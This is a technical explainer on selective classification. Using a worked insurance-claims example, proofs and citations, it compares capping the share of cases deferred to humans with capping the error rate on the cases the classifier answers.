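# Fixing the deferral rate or fixing the error rate: the two ways to set up a classifier that can abstain

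## How a classifier that can abstain trades coverage against error

Selective classification is the branch of machine learning that deals with classifiers that can abstain. An ordinary classifier puts every input into a category, however doubtful the case. A selective classifier adds a rule that decides, case by case, whether to answer or abstain, and in most workplaces a person handles the cases it abstains on. To set how often it abstains, the operator can either cap the share of cases that people handle and then minimize the error rate, or cap the error rate on the cases the machine handles and then automate as many as possible.

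The same choice now comes up well beyond ordinary classification. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that audit patient records, where someone must choose which finished audits to accept automatically and which to send to a clinician. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that decline questions they would probably get wrong. The same quantities apply in every case, and an invented example is enough to define them.

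### A day of 1,000 claims

An insurer receives 1,000 claims a day. A classifier marks each one "pay" or "refuse" and gives it a confidence score, a number used to rank claims by how likely the classifier's answer is to be correct. If the score reaches a threshold, the insurer uses the classifier's answer. Otherwise, a claims handler decides. Suppose the claims come in ten kinds, 100 of each a day, and all claims of one kind get the same score. Each row below sets the threshold at that row's score, so the classifier answers that kind of claim and every kind above it.

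| Kind | Confidence score | Conditional error | Coverage | Deferral rate | Wrong answers a day | Selective error | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97 | 0% | 10% | 90% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| B | 94 | 1% | 20% | 80% | 1 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| C | 91 | 2% | 30% | 70% | 3 | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| D | 86 | 5% | 40% | 60% | 8 | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| E | 80 | 7% | 50% | 50% | 15 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| F | 73 | 9% | 60% | 40% | 24 | 4.0% | 2.4% |
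| G | 65 | 11% | 70% | 30% | 35 | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| H | 52 | 21% | 80% | 20% | 56 | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| I | 38 | 34% | 90% | 10% | 90 | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| J | 21 | 40% | 100% | 0% | 130 | 13.0% | 13.0% |

At a threshold of 65, the classifier answers kinds A to G, which is 700 claims, and people get the other 300. Coverage, the share of all cases that the classifier answers itself, is 70%. The deferral rate is one minus coverage, or 30%. Of the 700 answers, 35 are wrong, so the selective error, the error rate among answered cases, is 35/700, or 5%. Joint error, the share of all cases that the classifier both answers and gets wrong, is 35/1,000, or 3.5%. It always equals selective error times coverage.

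Conditional error is the probability that the classifier is wrong on a particular input. At the threshold of 65, the selective error is 5%, but a claim of kind G has an 11% chance of a wrong verdict. The 5% is an average over easy and hard claims, and if the ranking is right, the claims just above the threshold are the most likely to be wrong among those the machine keeps. The third column of this toy example gives the conditional error. In real data, the same input seldom appears twice, so we can't observe conditional error directly and have to use the confidence score as a proxy.

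Selective and joint error are easy to mix up, but they can behave quite differently. Suppose the insurer ignores the scores and sends a random half of the claims to people. The machine now makes about 65 mistakes a day instead of 130, so joint error falls from 13% to 6.5%. Selective error stays at 13%, because the machine is no better on the claims it keeps. Studies of language models often report a "hallucination rate", which is a joint error. Zhang and colleagues object that withholding answers at random lowers this rate "without improving a single decision". Still, joint error measures how many mistakes get out per 1,000 claims received, which may be what the insurer cares about. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that selective error suits a patient who wants to know how far to trust a diagnosis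 the system has already accepted, and that joint error suits judging the whole system over every case that enters it.

The scores in the table are not probabilities, and they don't have to be, because a threshold uses only their order. For this reason, *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) equates the performance of a thresholded score with its quality as a ranking. Suppose the classifier gave kind J the top score by mistake but kept the rest of the order the same. At 70% coverage, it would answer kinds J and A to F and make 64 errors in 700 claims. Its selective error would be 9.1% instead of 5%, even though its accuracy over all 1,000 claims would still be 87%.

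A similar effect appears in the clinical audits. Chatrath and colleagues compared two agents that were almost equally accurate when working alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, the first needed human review of 39.2% of its audits and the second only 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases. This target covers all final decisions, including those made by clinicians, so it does not cap selective error. Because the agents' accuracy was so close, most of the gap presumably comes from differences in how well the review policy can identify each agent's wrong audits.

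*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two things that low confidence can mean. A case may be ambiguous, either because claims that deserve different verdicts look alike to the classifier or because the classifier is too simple to tell them apart. Or it may be novel, unlike anything in the training data. A score computed from the classifier's output suits ambiguous cases, while for novel ones designers typically put a separate filter in front of the classifier.

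### One curve, two problems

The risk–coverage curve plots the selective error in the table against coverage, with one point for each threshold. It rises from zero error at 10% coverage to 5% at 70% coverage and 13% when the classifier answers everything.

In symbols, let $f(x)$ be the classifier's answer on input $x$, $Y$ the right answer, $s(x)$ the confidence score and $\tau$ the threshold. The selection rule $g(x)$ is 1 (answer) when $s(x) \ge \tau$ and 0 (abstain) otherwise. Then coverage $\phi$, selective error $R$, joint error $J$ and conditional error $r(x)$ are

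$$\phi = \Pr[g(X)=1], \qquad R = \Pr[f(X)\neq Y \mid g(X)=1],$$

$$J = \Pr[f(X)\neq Y \text{ and } g(X)=1] = \phi R, \qquad r(x) = \Pr[f(x)\neq Y \mid X=x].$$

Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, state the operator's two problems in nearly this form. The coverage-constrained problem fixes a minimum coverage $c$, which amounts to a rejection budget of $1-c$, and minimises error:

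$$\min_{f,g} R \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi \ge c.$$

The error-constrained problem fixes a maximum error $\alpha$ and maximises coverage:

$$\max_{f,g} \phi \quad \text{subject to} \quad R \le \alpha.$$

A coverage constraint fixes the horizontal position on the curve. The insurer that can review 300 claims a day draws a vertical line at 70% coverage and reads off an error of 5%. An error constraint fixes the vertical position, so the insurer that tolerates 5% error draws a horizontal line there and reads off 70% coverage. Both end up with a threshold of 65. The next section proves that, under certain conditions, the two constraints lead to the same threshold.

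Whoever caps the error rate has to specify which error they mean. Suppose the insurer's limit is 3.5%. If the limit applies to selective error, the machine may answer kinds A to E, 500 claims, since adding F would bring the rate to 4%. If it applies to joint error, the machine may answer 700. The coverage-constrained problem does not have this ambiguity, because once coverage is fixed, joint error is selective error multiplied by a constant, and whatever minimises one minimises the other.

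Many working systems have two thresholds, whereas the insurer has one. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes a classifier that outputs the probability $p$ of a positive case, rejects automatically below a lower cutoff, accepts automatically above an upper one, and sends the cases in between to reviewers. If the probabilities are accurate and every mistake counts the same, the chance that the more likely verdict is wrong is $\min(p, 1-p)$. A fixed number of reviews is then most useful on the cases closest to $p = 0.5$, so the two cutoffs are symmetric around 0.5 and equivalent to a single threshold on confidence. Under the F1 score, which ignores correct negatives, the best range to review can be asymmetric.

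All of this requires an adjustable threshold. Some language models learn during training when to abstain, so each has a single point in the risk–coverage plane rather than a curve. Zhang and colleagues found that the coverage of one such method, TruthRL, hardly changed even when they retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. An operator cannot set a limit on either deferral or error for such a model, and it cannot be compared fairly with a model at a different coverage. In their example, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second model might also reach 99% on its 5% most confident answers. They therefore move the adjustable system's threshold until both have the same coverage, then compare their errors.

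### Abstaining and deferring

When the insurer's classifier abstains, it defers to a claims handler, who decides the claim. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) describes this kind of deferral as a routing or escalation decision. When a language model abstains, the user may simply go without an answer, which is not deferral. The classifier's coverage, selective error and joint error are the same whatever happens to the 300 claims it abstains on.

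What happens after the classifier abstains affects what the system should optimise. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) wrote two loss functions to show this. With plain rejection, each abstention adds a constant to the loss. With learning to defer, each abstention adds whatever loss the human incurs on that case. They proved that rejection is the special case of learning to defer in which the human's expected performance is the same on every case, for instance because the human is always right. Human reviewers' performance does vary, and a later section covers the effects of their errors.

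### From Chow to the risk–coverage curve

Both ways of posing the problem predate most of machine learning. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked on machines that read printed characters, which were often garbled by worn print and electrical noise. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, minimised expected cost, with a preset weight for each consequence of the system's decisions. He also minimised the error rate for a given rejection rate, which is the coverage-constrained problem. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection in the optimal system. The rule from this work is to reject an input when its conditional error exceeds the cost of a rejection.

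That rule needs a cost for abstaining. Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, thought such costs were hard to estimate in many applications and proposed two models that don't need one. The bounded-abstention model caps the fraction of cases the classifier may skip, and the bounded-improvement model caps the misclassification cost per case it classifies. He called the two models inverses and expected very similar results. On 15 standard datasets, the results were similar but not equal. When he capped abstentions, the actual fraction differed from its target by an average of 8% in relative terms. When he set a target for the reduction in cost, the average miss was 31%, with a very wide spread, and he concluded that the bounded-improvement model was more sensitive. On average, the cost fell by more than the target.

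Most of the present vocabulary comes from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They defined the selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that answers and one that selects, and studied the "risk-coverage trade-off". The word "coverage" is older; Pietraszek cites coverage–accuracy graphs from 1994. El-Yaniv and Wiener called the question of which model is right ill-defined and said the answer depends on the application. They preferred to put bounds on the whole curve, from which an operator could solve any of the models. Their paper plots risk horizontally and coverage vertically, the reverse of the usual practice today.

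Researchers have continued to introduce new names for the same concepts. The 2021 preprint *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* presented the "bounded-coverage model" as a new definition. The journal version (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) credited the idea to Pietraszek and adopted his name for it. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) also used "bounded-rejection", and *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) describes joint error as "accepted-error mass". The table matches the most common variants.

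| Term | Other names for it |
|---|---|
| Selective classifier | classifier with a reject option; abstaining classifier; predictor plus rejector |
| Coverage | answer rate; acceptance rate |
| Deferral rate | rejection rate; reject rate; abstention rate |
| Selective error | selective risk; risk; selective error rate; one minus "select accuracy"; "risk@coverage" when measured at a stated coverage |
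| Joint error | generalized risk; accepted-error mass; rate of silent failures; hallucination rate |
| Conditional error | conditional risk |
| Confidence score | confidence function; soft selection; with the order reversed, uncertainty score |
| Risk–coverage curve | accuracy–rejection curve and coverage–accuracy graph, which plot accuracy instead of error; the joint-error version is the generalized risk–coverage curve or error-retention curve |
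| Coverage-constrained problem | bounded-abstention, bounded-coverage or bounded-rejection model |
| Error-constrained problem | bounded-improvement model, when the cap is on selective error |

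## Why the two problems have the same solutions, and where the equivalence stops

The insurer with a 30% rejection budget and the insurer with a 5% cap on selective error ended up with the same threshold. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek proved that, whenever the operator knows how the data are distributed, both problems have a solution of the same form. The solution uses the best ordinary classifier, answers every case whose conditional error is below some threshold $t$, defers every case above it, and answers a certain fraction of any cases exactly at $t$. Chow's cost model, in which the operator sets a penalty for each deferral instead of a limit, also has a solution of this form. The models differ only in how the operator's number determines $t$.

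According to Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), Chow solved the coverage-constrained problem in 1957 for data without ties. Their paper, *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, extended his solution to every two-class distribution. Pietraszek posed the error-constrained problem in 2005 and solved it numerically for one kind of classifier. Franc and Prusa derived the general solution in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty* (2019).

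### The classifier first, then the threshold

The operator can choose the classifier $f$ and the selection rule $g$ separately. Once $g$ is fixed, so is coverage, and $f$ only has to make as few mistakes as possible on the cases the machine answers. The Bayes classifier gives the most probable answer to every input, so it has the lowest possible conditional error on each one. Replacing any other classifier with it leaves coverage unchanged and cannot raise selective or joint error. Other classifiers can be just as good, because answers on deferred cases make no difference. If some mistakes are worse than others, the same argument works with expected loss in place of conditional error.

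Nobody has the Bayes classifier for a real problem, but the rest of the proof works for any fixed classifier if $r(x)$ is that classifier's own conditional error. The separation holds less generally because it relies on choosing the answer to each input independently. An engineer who must pick $f$ from a limited family, such as straight-line boundaries, can't do that. The best line for all 1,000 claims may not be the best line for the 700 easiest. Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama (2020), in *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction*, describe the choice of what to reject as "intimately coupled" with the choice of classifier for everything else.

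### Accepting the safest cases first

With a fixed classifier, the solution to the coverage-constrained problem is almost obvious. The insurer's machine has to answer 700 of the 1,000 claims, so it should answer the 700 with the lowest conditional error. Any other choice of 700 replaces some claims of kinds A to G with the same number of kinds H to J, which raises the expected number of mistakes. For example, replacing ten claims of kind G with ten of kind H adds one expected mistake.

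A slightly more formal version of this exchange argument covers all the models at once. Let $g(x)$ now be the probability of answering input $x$, anywhere from 0 to 1, so that $\phi = E[g(X)]$, $J = E[g(X)\,r(X)]$ and $R = J/\phi$. Write $g_t$ for the threshold rule:

$$g_t(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r(x) < t,\\ q & \text{if } r(x) = t,\\ 0 & \text{if } r(x) > t.\end{cases}$$

Compare $g_t$ with any other rule $g$. Where $r(x) < t$, the threshold rule answers everything, so $g - g_t$ is zero or negative, and so is $r - t$. Where $r(x) > t$, the threshold rule answers nothing, and both differences are zero or positive. The product $(g - g_t)(r - t)$ is therefore never negative, and averaging it over all inputs gives

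$$J(g) - J(g_t) \;\ge\; t\,[\phi(g) - \phi(g_t)].$$

Compared with $g_t$, a rule that answers more cases makes at least $t$ extra mistakes per extra case, and a rule that answers fewer avoids at most $t$ mistakes per additional case it defers.

In Chow's model, each deferral counts as $d$ mistakes, so the total loss per case is $J + d(1-\phi)$. Setting $t = d$ in the inequality shows that no rule has a lower total loss than $g_d$, the rule whose threshold equals the deferral penalty.

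For the coverage-constrained problem, choose $t$ and $q$ so that $g_t$ has exactly the required coverage $c$. Any other rule with that coverage makes at least as many mistakes as $g_t$. A rule with more coverage makes at least $t$ additional mistakes per additional case. The selective error of $g_t$ is at most $t$, because $g_t$ answers no case whose error probability is above $t$, so the additional cases can't lower it. Therefore $g_t$ minimizes selective error, as Franc, Prusa and Voracek proved. It also minimizes joint error, the measure in the theorem of Shekhar and colleagues.

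### An error cap works like an allowance

The error-constrained problem looks harder because selective error is a ratio with $g$ in both the numerator and the denominator. Franc and Prusa removed the ratio. Multiplying $R \le \alpha$ by coverage gives $E[g(X)\,r(X)] \le \alpha\,E[g(X)]$, which rearranges to

$$E\big[g(X)\,(r(X) - \alpha)\big] \le 0.$$

This constraint is linear in $g$ and can be read as an allowance for mistakes. Each answered case with conditional error below the cap adds $\alpha - r(x)$ to the allowance, and each one with conditional error above the cap uses up $r(x) - \alpha$.

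Under the insurer's 5% cap, the 100 claims of kind A add five mistakes to the allowance, kind B adds four and kind C adds three, for a total of 12. Kind D, at exactly 5%, changes nothing. Kinds E, F and G use two, four and six, which leaves nothing for kind H. Every claim counts equally toward coverage, so the insurer should first answer the claims that use the least of the allowance, which again means answering in order of conditional error, from lowest to highest.

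A Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ turns this into a formula for the threshold. It attaches a price, in units of coverage, to each unit of the allowance, so that the operator maximizes

$$E[g(X)] - \mu\,E\big[g(X)(r(X)-\alpha)\big] = E\big[g(X)\,\{1 - \mu\,(r(X) - \alpha)\}\big].$$

The operator can now choose $g(x)$ separately for each input, answering whenever the expression in braces is positive. For $\mu > 0$, that means answering when

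$$r(x) < \alpha + \frac{1}{\mu}.$$

So the threshold exceeds the cap by $1/\mu$. The more very safe cases there are, the riskier the other cases the classifier can accept while keeping the average risk within the cap. Franc, Prusa and Voracek define the same gap without a multiplier, as the largest $b$ for which the cases with $r(x)$ up to $\alpha + b$ together satisfy the cap. They handle ties separately.

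Strictly speaking, the multiplier argument only suggests the answer. It is a standard method when there are finitely many kinds of input. With infinitely many it needs a more general duality theorem, and Průša and Franc (2024), in *Constrained Binary Decision Making*, preferred a direct proof for that reason. The exchange inequality supplies one here. Let $g_t$ have selective error exactly $\alpha$, and let $g$ be any rule that respects the cap. Then $J(g_t) = \alpha\,\phi(g_t)$ and $J(g) \le \alpha\,\phi(g)$, so

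$$t\,[\phi(g)-\phi(g_t)] \;\le\; J(g)-J(g_t) \;\le\; \alpha\,[\phi(g)-\phi(g_t)].$$

If $t$ is greater than $\alpha$, both can hold only when $\phi(g) \le \phi(g_t)$, so no rule that stays within the cap has higher coverage than $g_t$. $t$ is greater than $\alpha$ whenever some answered case has a risk below the cap, because other answered cases must then have risks above it for the average to equal $\alpha$.

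A cap on joint error is simpler still, because the constraint $E[g(X)\,r(X)] \le \alpha$ is already linear. The same steps give a threshold of $1/\mu$. Every accepted case now uses some of the allowance, instead of some cases adding to it. This version is a form of the Neyman–Pearson problem from classical statistics, which Průša and Franc treat as part of the same family. That problem is to accept as much as possible of one distribution while limiting how much of another is accepted, and its solution is a threshold on the ratio of their densities. For a joint-error cap, the two distributions are those of all cases and of the cases the classifier gets wrong, and the ratio of the second density to the first is proportional to $r(x)$.

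### An example with a formula for everything

Gangrade and colleagues give an example simple enough to solve by hand. The input $x$ is a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the right answer is 1 with probability $x$ and 0 otherwise. The best classifier answers 1 when $x$ is above one half, so its conditional error is $\min(x, 1-x)$. This error is close to 0 when $x$ is near 0 or 1, and rises to one half at $x = 0.5$.

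A classifier that answers every case with conditional error below $t$ answers when $x < t$ or $x > 1-t$, which covers a fraction $2t$ of the cases. The threshold at coverage $c$ is therefore $c/2$. Conditional error is spread evenly between 0 and $c/2$ among the answered cases, so selective error is $c/4$ and joint error is $c^2/4$.

| Coverage, $c$ | Threshold on conditional error, $c/2$ | Selective error, $c/4$ | Joint error, $c^2/4$ |
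|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| 20% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 44.7% | 22.4% | 11.2% | 5% |
| 70% | 35% | 17.5% | 12.25% |
| 100% | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Each row describes one rule, which an operator can reach by fixing the number in any column. The second column is also Chow's penalty for a deferral, relative to a mistake. Someone who thinks a deferral is a tenth as bad as a mistake, someone who requires 20% coverage, and someone who caps selective error at 5% all answer the same cases. For the 5% cap, the multiplier is 20, so the threshold is $0.05 + 1/20 = 10\%$.

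Gangrade and colleagues cap joint error at $\varepsilon$ and obtain coverage of $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. A 5% cap therefore allows about 45% coverage, more than twice what a 5% cap on selective error allows. They call the coverage-constrained form equivalent but choose the error-constrained form because they want very low error rates. They acknowledge that the coverage-constrained form may suit some applications better.

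### Average error and marginal error

At 20% coverage in this example, the classifier's average error rate is 5%, but it is wrong on about 10% of the answers closest to the threshold. That 10% is the marginal error, the error rate on the next few cases the classifier would answer if the operator raised coverage slightly.

Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, wrote down two integrals that make the relation exact. Let $w$ be the probability that the classifier's answer is right, with density $p(w)$, and suppose there are two classes, so that $w$ is at least one half. If the classifier answers when $w \ge 1-t$, then

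$$1-\phi = \int_{1/2}^{1-t} p(w)\,dw, \qquad J = \int_{1-t}^{1} (1-w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

Raising $t$ a little moves a thin slice of cases out of the integral for deferrals and into the integral for joint error, where each case counts for its own error probability, which is $t$. Hence $dJ/d\phi = t$. On a graph of joint error against coverage, the threshold is the slope of the curve, while selective error is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the same point. Selective error changes at the rate

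$$\frac{dR}{d\phi} = \frac{t - R}{\phi},$$

so it keeps rising as long as the marginal error exceeds the average.

Capping selective error at 5% does not guarantee that every answer is at least 95% likely to be right. To guarantee that, an operator must defer whenever the chance of error exceeds 5%, which cuts coverage in the uniform example from 20% to 10%. This is the same rule as setting the penalty for deferring at 5% of the penalty for an error.

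Hellman and Raviv also found a limit on how many cases a given threshold can send to people. Every deferred case has a conditional error of at least $t$, so the overall error without deferral is at least $t$ times the deferral rate. The insurer's classifier is wrong on 13% of all claims. If it defers only claims with a conditional error above 20%, it can defer at most 13/20, or 65%, of claims, whatever the shape of the curve. It would defer 30% of the claims in the table.

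The difference between average and marginal error also explains why the choice of error measure matters when the operator caps error. In the uniform example, a 5% limit on selective error allows a risk of up to 10% on the hardest answered cases, while a 5% limit on joint error allows up to 22%. If the operator limits coverage instead, and the limit binds, the marginal error is the same under either measure.

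### Ties

The fraction $q$ in the threshold rule matters when many cases have the same conditional error, which does not happen in the uniform example. Suppose 60% of cases have a conditional error of 1%, 30% have 10%, and the remaining 10% have 40%. The operator caps selective error at 3%.

Answering only the safest group gives 60% coverage at 1% error. Adding the whole middle group gives 90% coverage, but the error is then $(0.006 + 0.030)/0.90$, or 4%, which breaks the cap. The best rule answers part of the middle group. The safest group adds $0.60 \times 0.02 = 0.012$ to the allowance, and the middle group would use up $0.30 \times 0.07 = 0.021$ if the classifier answered all of it. The fraction it can answer is

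$$q = \frac{0.012}{0.021} \approx 57\%,$$

for a coverage of $0.60 + 0.57 \times 0.30$, or about 77%. The threshold sits at 10%, which is the 3% cap plus a gap of 7%.

An operator who asks for 77.1% coverage instead answers the same 57% of the middle group. Chow's penalty for deferring gives less precise control here. With a penalty just below 10%, the optimal rule answers 60% of cases, and with a penalty just above 10% it answers 90%. At exactly 10%, every coverage in between has the same total loss, equivalent to 4.6 mistakes per 100 cases. Franc and Prusa point out that the treatment of tied cases is arbitrary in the cost model, but in general not when the operator caps the error.

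The optimality conditions fix only the share of the tied group that the classifier answers, so it can choose that 57% with or without a coin toss for each case, as long as the choice is unrelated to which answers are wrong. When the conditional error varies continuously, as in the uniform example, ties have probability zero and a plain threshold is enough.

Pietraszek found the same effect in a different setting, with abstaining classifiers he built from a ROC curve. This curve plots the share of positive cases a classifier catches against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, with one point per cutoff. His classifiers use two cutoffs and abstain in between. The curve's convex hull is made of straight segments that meet at corners, and a classifier can reach a point inside a segment by choosing at random between the cutoffs at its ends. When the operator sets penalties for errors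 and abstentions, there is always an optimal pair of cutoffs at corners. Pietraszek proved that there may be no such pair when the operator instead limits abstentions or error.

In his counterexample, positive and negative cases are equally common and the corners are at (0, 0), (0.5, 1) and (1, 1). A quarter of the cases are then certain negatives, and the other three quarters are tied, with a conditional error of one third each. Suppose the classifier may abstain on less than a quarter of cases. Using any two different corners would make it abstain on at least a quarter, so a classifier limited to corners has to answer everything, with 25% error. If it could instead abstain on 15% of cases, all from the tied group, its selective error would fall to $0.20/0.85$, or 23.5%. The best rule therefore answers only part of the tied group, which corresponds to the straight segment from (0, 0) to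 (0.5, 1). In practice, Pietraszek interpolated between cutoffs instead of choosing at random, because the results were more stable.

### Limits that no rule can meet, and limits that change nothing

The three groups of tied cases also show where the correspondence between limits fails. A 0.5% cap on selective error is unattainable because even the safest group has a 1% error rate. The classifier can comply only by answering nothing, which leaves selective error undefined. It can always meet a coverage requirement by answering more cases, and it can meet any positive cap on joint error while still answering some. With a 0.5% cap on joint error, for example, it can answer five sixths of the safest group, for 50% coverage.

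At the other end, a cap can be too loose to have any effect. Answering every case gives an error rate of 7.6%, so caps of 8%, 20% and 50% all lead to full coverage and the same 7.6% error. The multiplier is then zero, and no case is too risky to answer. In the cost model, the classifier also answers every case when the penalty for deferral exceeds the highest conditional error, here 40%.

The two problems can also have different solutions where the selective error curve is flat. Suppose the safest group contains 60% of cases, all with a 1% chance of error, and the operator minimizes selective error while requiring at least 30% coverage. Every coverage from 30% to 60% is optimal, but only 60% also solves the error-constrained problem with a 1% cap. The theorem for the coverage-constrained problem in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* implies that every optimal rule has exactly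 the required coverage, which is true only if some cases are safer than those at the threshold. Choosing the rule with the most coverage among those with equal error fixes the mismatch. If cases are ranked correctly, selective error can be flat only at the start of the curve, because later groups of tied cases have error above the average so far and raise it steadily.

### Scores that put cases in the wrong order

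So far, the operator has known the conditional error. Real systems use a confidence score, and Franc, Prusa and Voracek worked out how good that score has to be. They define a proper uncertainty score as any function $s$ for which

$$r(x) < r(x') \;\Rightarrow\; s(x) < s(x').$$

If a confidence score ranks safer cases above riskier ones, a threshold on it can solve each of the three models, except when cases have equal risk. A proper score may also rank those tied cases, and a threshold can then separate them without randomization.

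The equivalence weakens when the scores are in the wrong order. In the earlier example, the insurer's classifier mistakenly gives the top score to kind J, which has a 40% conditional error. As the threshold falls, the classifier answers kind J first and then kinds A to I.

| Coverage | Wrong answers a day | Selective error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 40.0% |
| 20% | 40 | 20.0% |
| 30% | 41 | 13.7% |
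| 40% | 43 | 10.8% |
| 50% | 48 | 9.6% |
| 60% | 55 | 9.2% |
| 70% | 64 | 9.1% |
| 80% | 75 | 9.4% |
| 90% | 96 | 10.7% |
| 100% | 130 | 13.0% |

The curve now falls before it rises. An insurer that sets coverage at exactly 30% gets a selective error of 13.7%, while 70% coverage would give 9.1%. If the insurer treats 30% as a minimum instead, the best threshold is the one that gives 70% coverage, and the same is true for every minimum from 10% to 70%. No threshold meets a 5% error cap, which the correct ranking meets at 70% coverage. Coverages from 50% to 80% meet a 10% cap, and the solution is 80%. But an insurer that started with the strictest threshold and relaxed it until the error exceeded the cap would stop immediately and automate nothing.

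Even the coverage-constrained problem now depends on the error measure. If coverage must be at least 50%, minimizing selective error gives 70% coverage, while minimizing joint error gives 50%, because the classifier makes 48 mistakes at 50% coverage and 64 at 70%.

Misranking of this kind does occur. Franc, Prusa and Voracek tested software that locates landmarks such as the eyes and mouth in photographs of faces. When they used the program's face-detection score as its confidence, some photographs with very badly placed landmarks had among the best scores, so selective error was high at low coverage. They also used two methods to train new scores from examples. The first trains the score to predict the classifier's loss on each input. The second penalizes each mistake according to how many inputs have equal or lower confidence, so high-confidence mistakes are penalized most. On the face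 data, the average error over all coverage levels fell from 3.5 with the original score to 2.8 with the first method and 2.6 with the second.

On 11 standard classification datasets, the second method beat the usual score for support vector machines, which is based on distance from the decision boundary, every time. It beat the class probabilities from logistic regression on nine. On one of the two exceptions, a set of handwritten digits, the score trained to rank had more than twice the average error of logistic regression's probabilities.

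Probabilities estimated from data can misrank cases too. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. This can help if, say, the classifier is overconfident about "refuse" but not about "pay", because a single threshold treats a score of 80 as equally safe for either verdict.

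Recalibrating the score usually doesn't help, because common calibration methods stretch or compress the scores to match observed accuracy without changing their order, so kind J would still come first. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) divides the shortfall of a selective classifier into several sources. One is ranking error, the accuracy lost at a given coverage solely by choosing the wrong cases to answer. For the insurer at 70% coverage, that loss is 9.1% minus 5%, or 4.1 percentage points. In the paper's experiments on synthetic data and on vision and language benchmarks, only methods that used richer information about each input improved the ordering appreciably.

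### What survives on the Pareto frontier

Part of the equivalence holds even with a bad score. A rule is efficient, or on the Pareto frontier, if no available rule is at least as good on both coverage and error and strictly better on one of them. If the minimum coverage is set to an efficient rule's own coverage, no available rule that meets the minimum has a lower error, since such a rule would be better on error and no worse on coverage. For the same reason, if the error cap is set to the efficient rule's own error, no available rule that meets the cap has higher coverage. So every efficient rule solves both problems when the limits are set this way.

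This argument makes no assumption about the classifier, the score or the shape of the curve, so it would apply equally to a choice among five finished products. For the misranked claims, the thresholds with at least 70% coverage are efficient under selective error, and the insurer can still replace a coverage limit with an error limit at any of them. No threshold with coverage below 70% solves either problem.

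Setting a price on deferrals yields fewer of these rules. Suppose the insurer cares about joint error. Every threshold from 20% coverage upward is then efficient, because each step adds both coverage and mistakes. A 5% cap on joint error allows 50 mistakes a day and leads to 50% coverage, with 48 mistakes. No price leads to 50% coverage, because it is better than deferring everything only if a deferral costs more than 9.6% of a mistake, and better than 70% coverage only if a deferral costs less than 8% of a mistake. At every price, the insurer should either automate nothing or automate at least 70%.

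If the operator may mix rules at random, every efficient rule again minimizes some weighted sum of errors and deferrals. For example, the insurer can keep the threshold for 70% coverage and pass a random 200 of the 700 answered claims to people. Coverage is then 50%, and the machine makes about 46 mistakes, fewer than the 48 it makes when the score picks all the deferred claims.

A second limit changes how cases should be ranked. Průša and Franc considered minimizing a classifier's selective error while requiring it to answer enough familiar inputs and let through few novel ones. The best score is then $r(x) + \beta\,h(x)$, where $h(x)$ measures how much more likely the input is under the novel distribution than under the familiar one. The weight $\beta$ depends on the limits, so tightening one can change which of two cases the classifier should answer first, and no single risk–coverage curve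 contains all the solutions. Průša and Franc left open whether a score of this kind exists for any number of additional limits. The ranking also changes if deferring some cases causes a greater loss than deferring others, as happens when human reviewers make mistakes.

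## The case for fixing how many cases go to humans

Hiring and rosters determine how many claims an insurer's staff can review in a day, usually long before those claims arrive. If the classifier defers more than that, the extra claims wait. The main argument for the coverage constraint is that it sets the deferral rate according to this capacity. Shekhar and colleagues recommend it when nobody can put a precise cost on deferring a case, but people can process only a limited number of deferred cases.

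An operator can also always meet this constraint, unlike a cap on selective error. It is easy to check, because the insurer only has to count the deferred claims. To measure its error rate, the insurer would have to find the right verdict on claims that nobody has looked at. Similarly, in the model of a language model backed by experts in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), the system gets feedback on whether an answer was right only if it sends the question to an expert.

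### From staffing to a rejection budget

Pietraszek turned staffing into a formula. Suppose cases arrive at a constant rate $c$ (here an arrival rate, not a minimum coverage) and people process them at a constant rate $m$, which is lower. If the classifier defers a fraction $k$, people receive $kc$ cases per unit of time. They keep up only if $kc \le m$, so

$$k \le k_{\max} = \frac{m}{c}, \qquad \phi \ge 1 - \frac{m}{c}.$$

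Six handlers who each decide 50 claims a day give $m = 300$. With 1,000 claims arriving a day, the budget is 30%, which leads to the threshold of 65 and the 5% selective error in the earlier table. If two handlers go on leave, the budget drops to 20% and selective error rises to 7%. If all six stay but claims increase to 1,200 a day, the budget drops to 25%. An insurer that left the threshold at 65 would defer 360 claims a day and fall 60 further behind each day. After 20 working days the backlog would be 1,200 claims, and each newly deferred claim would wait behind four days' work for the whole team.

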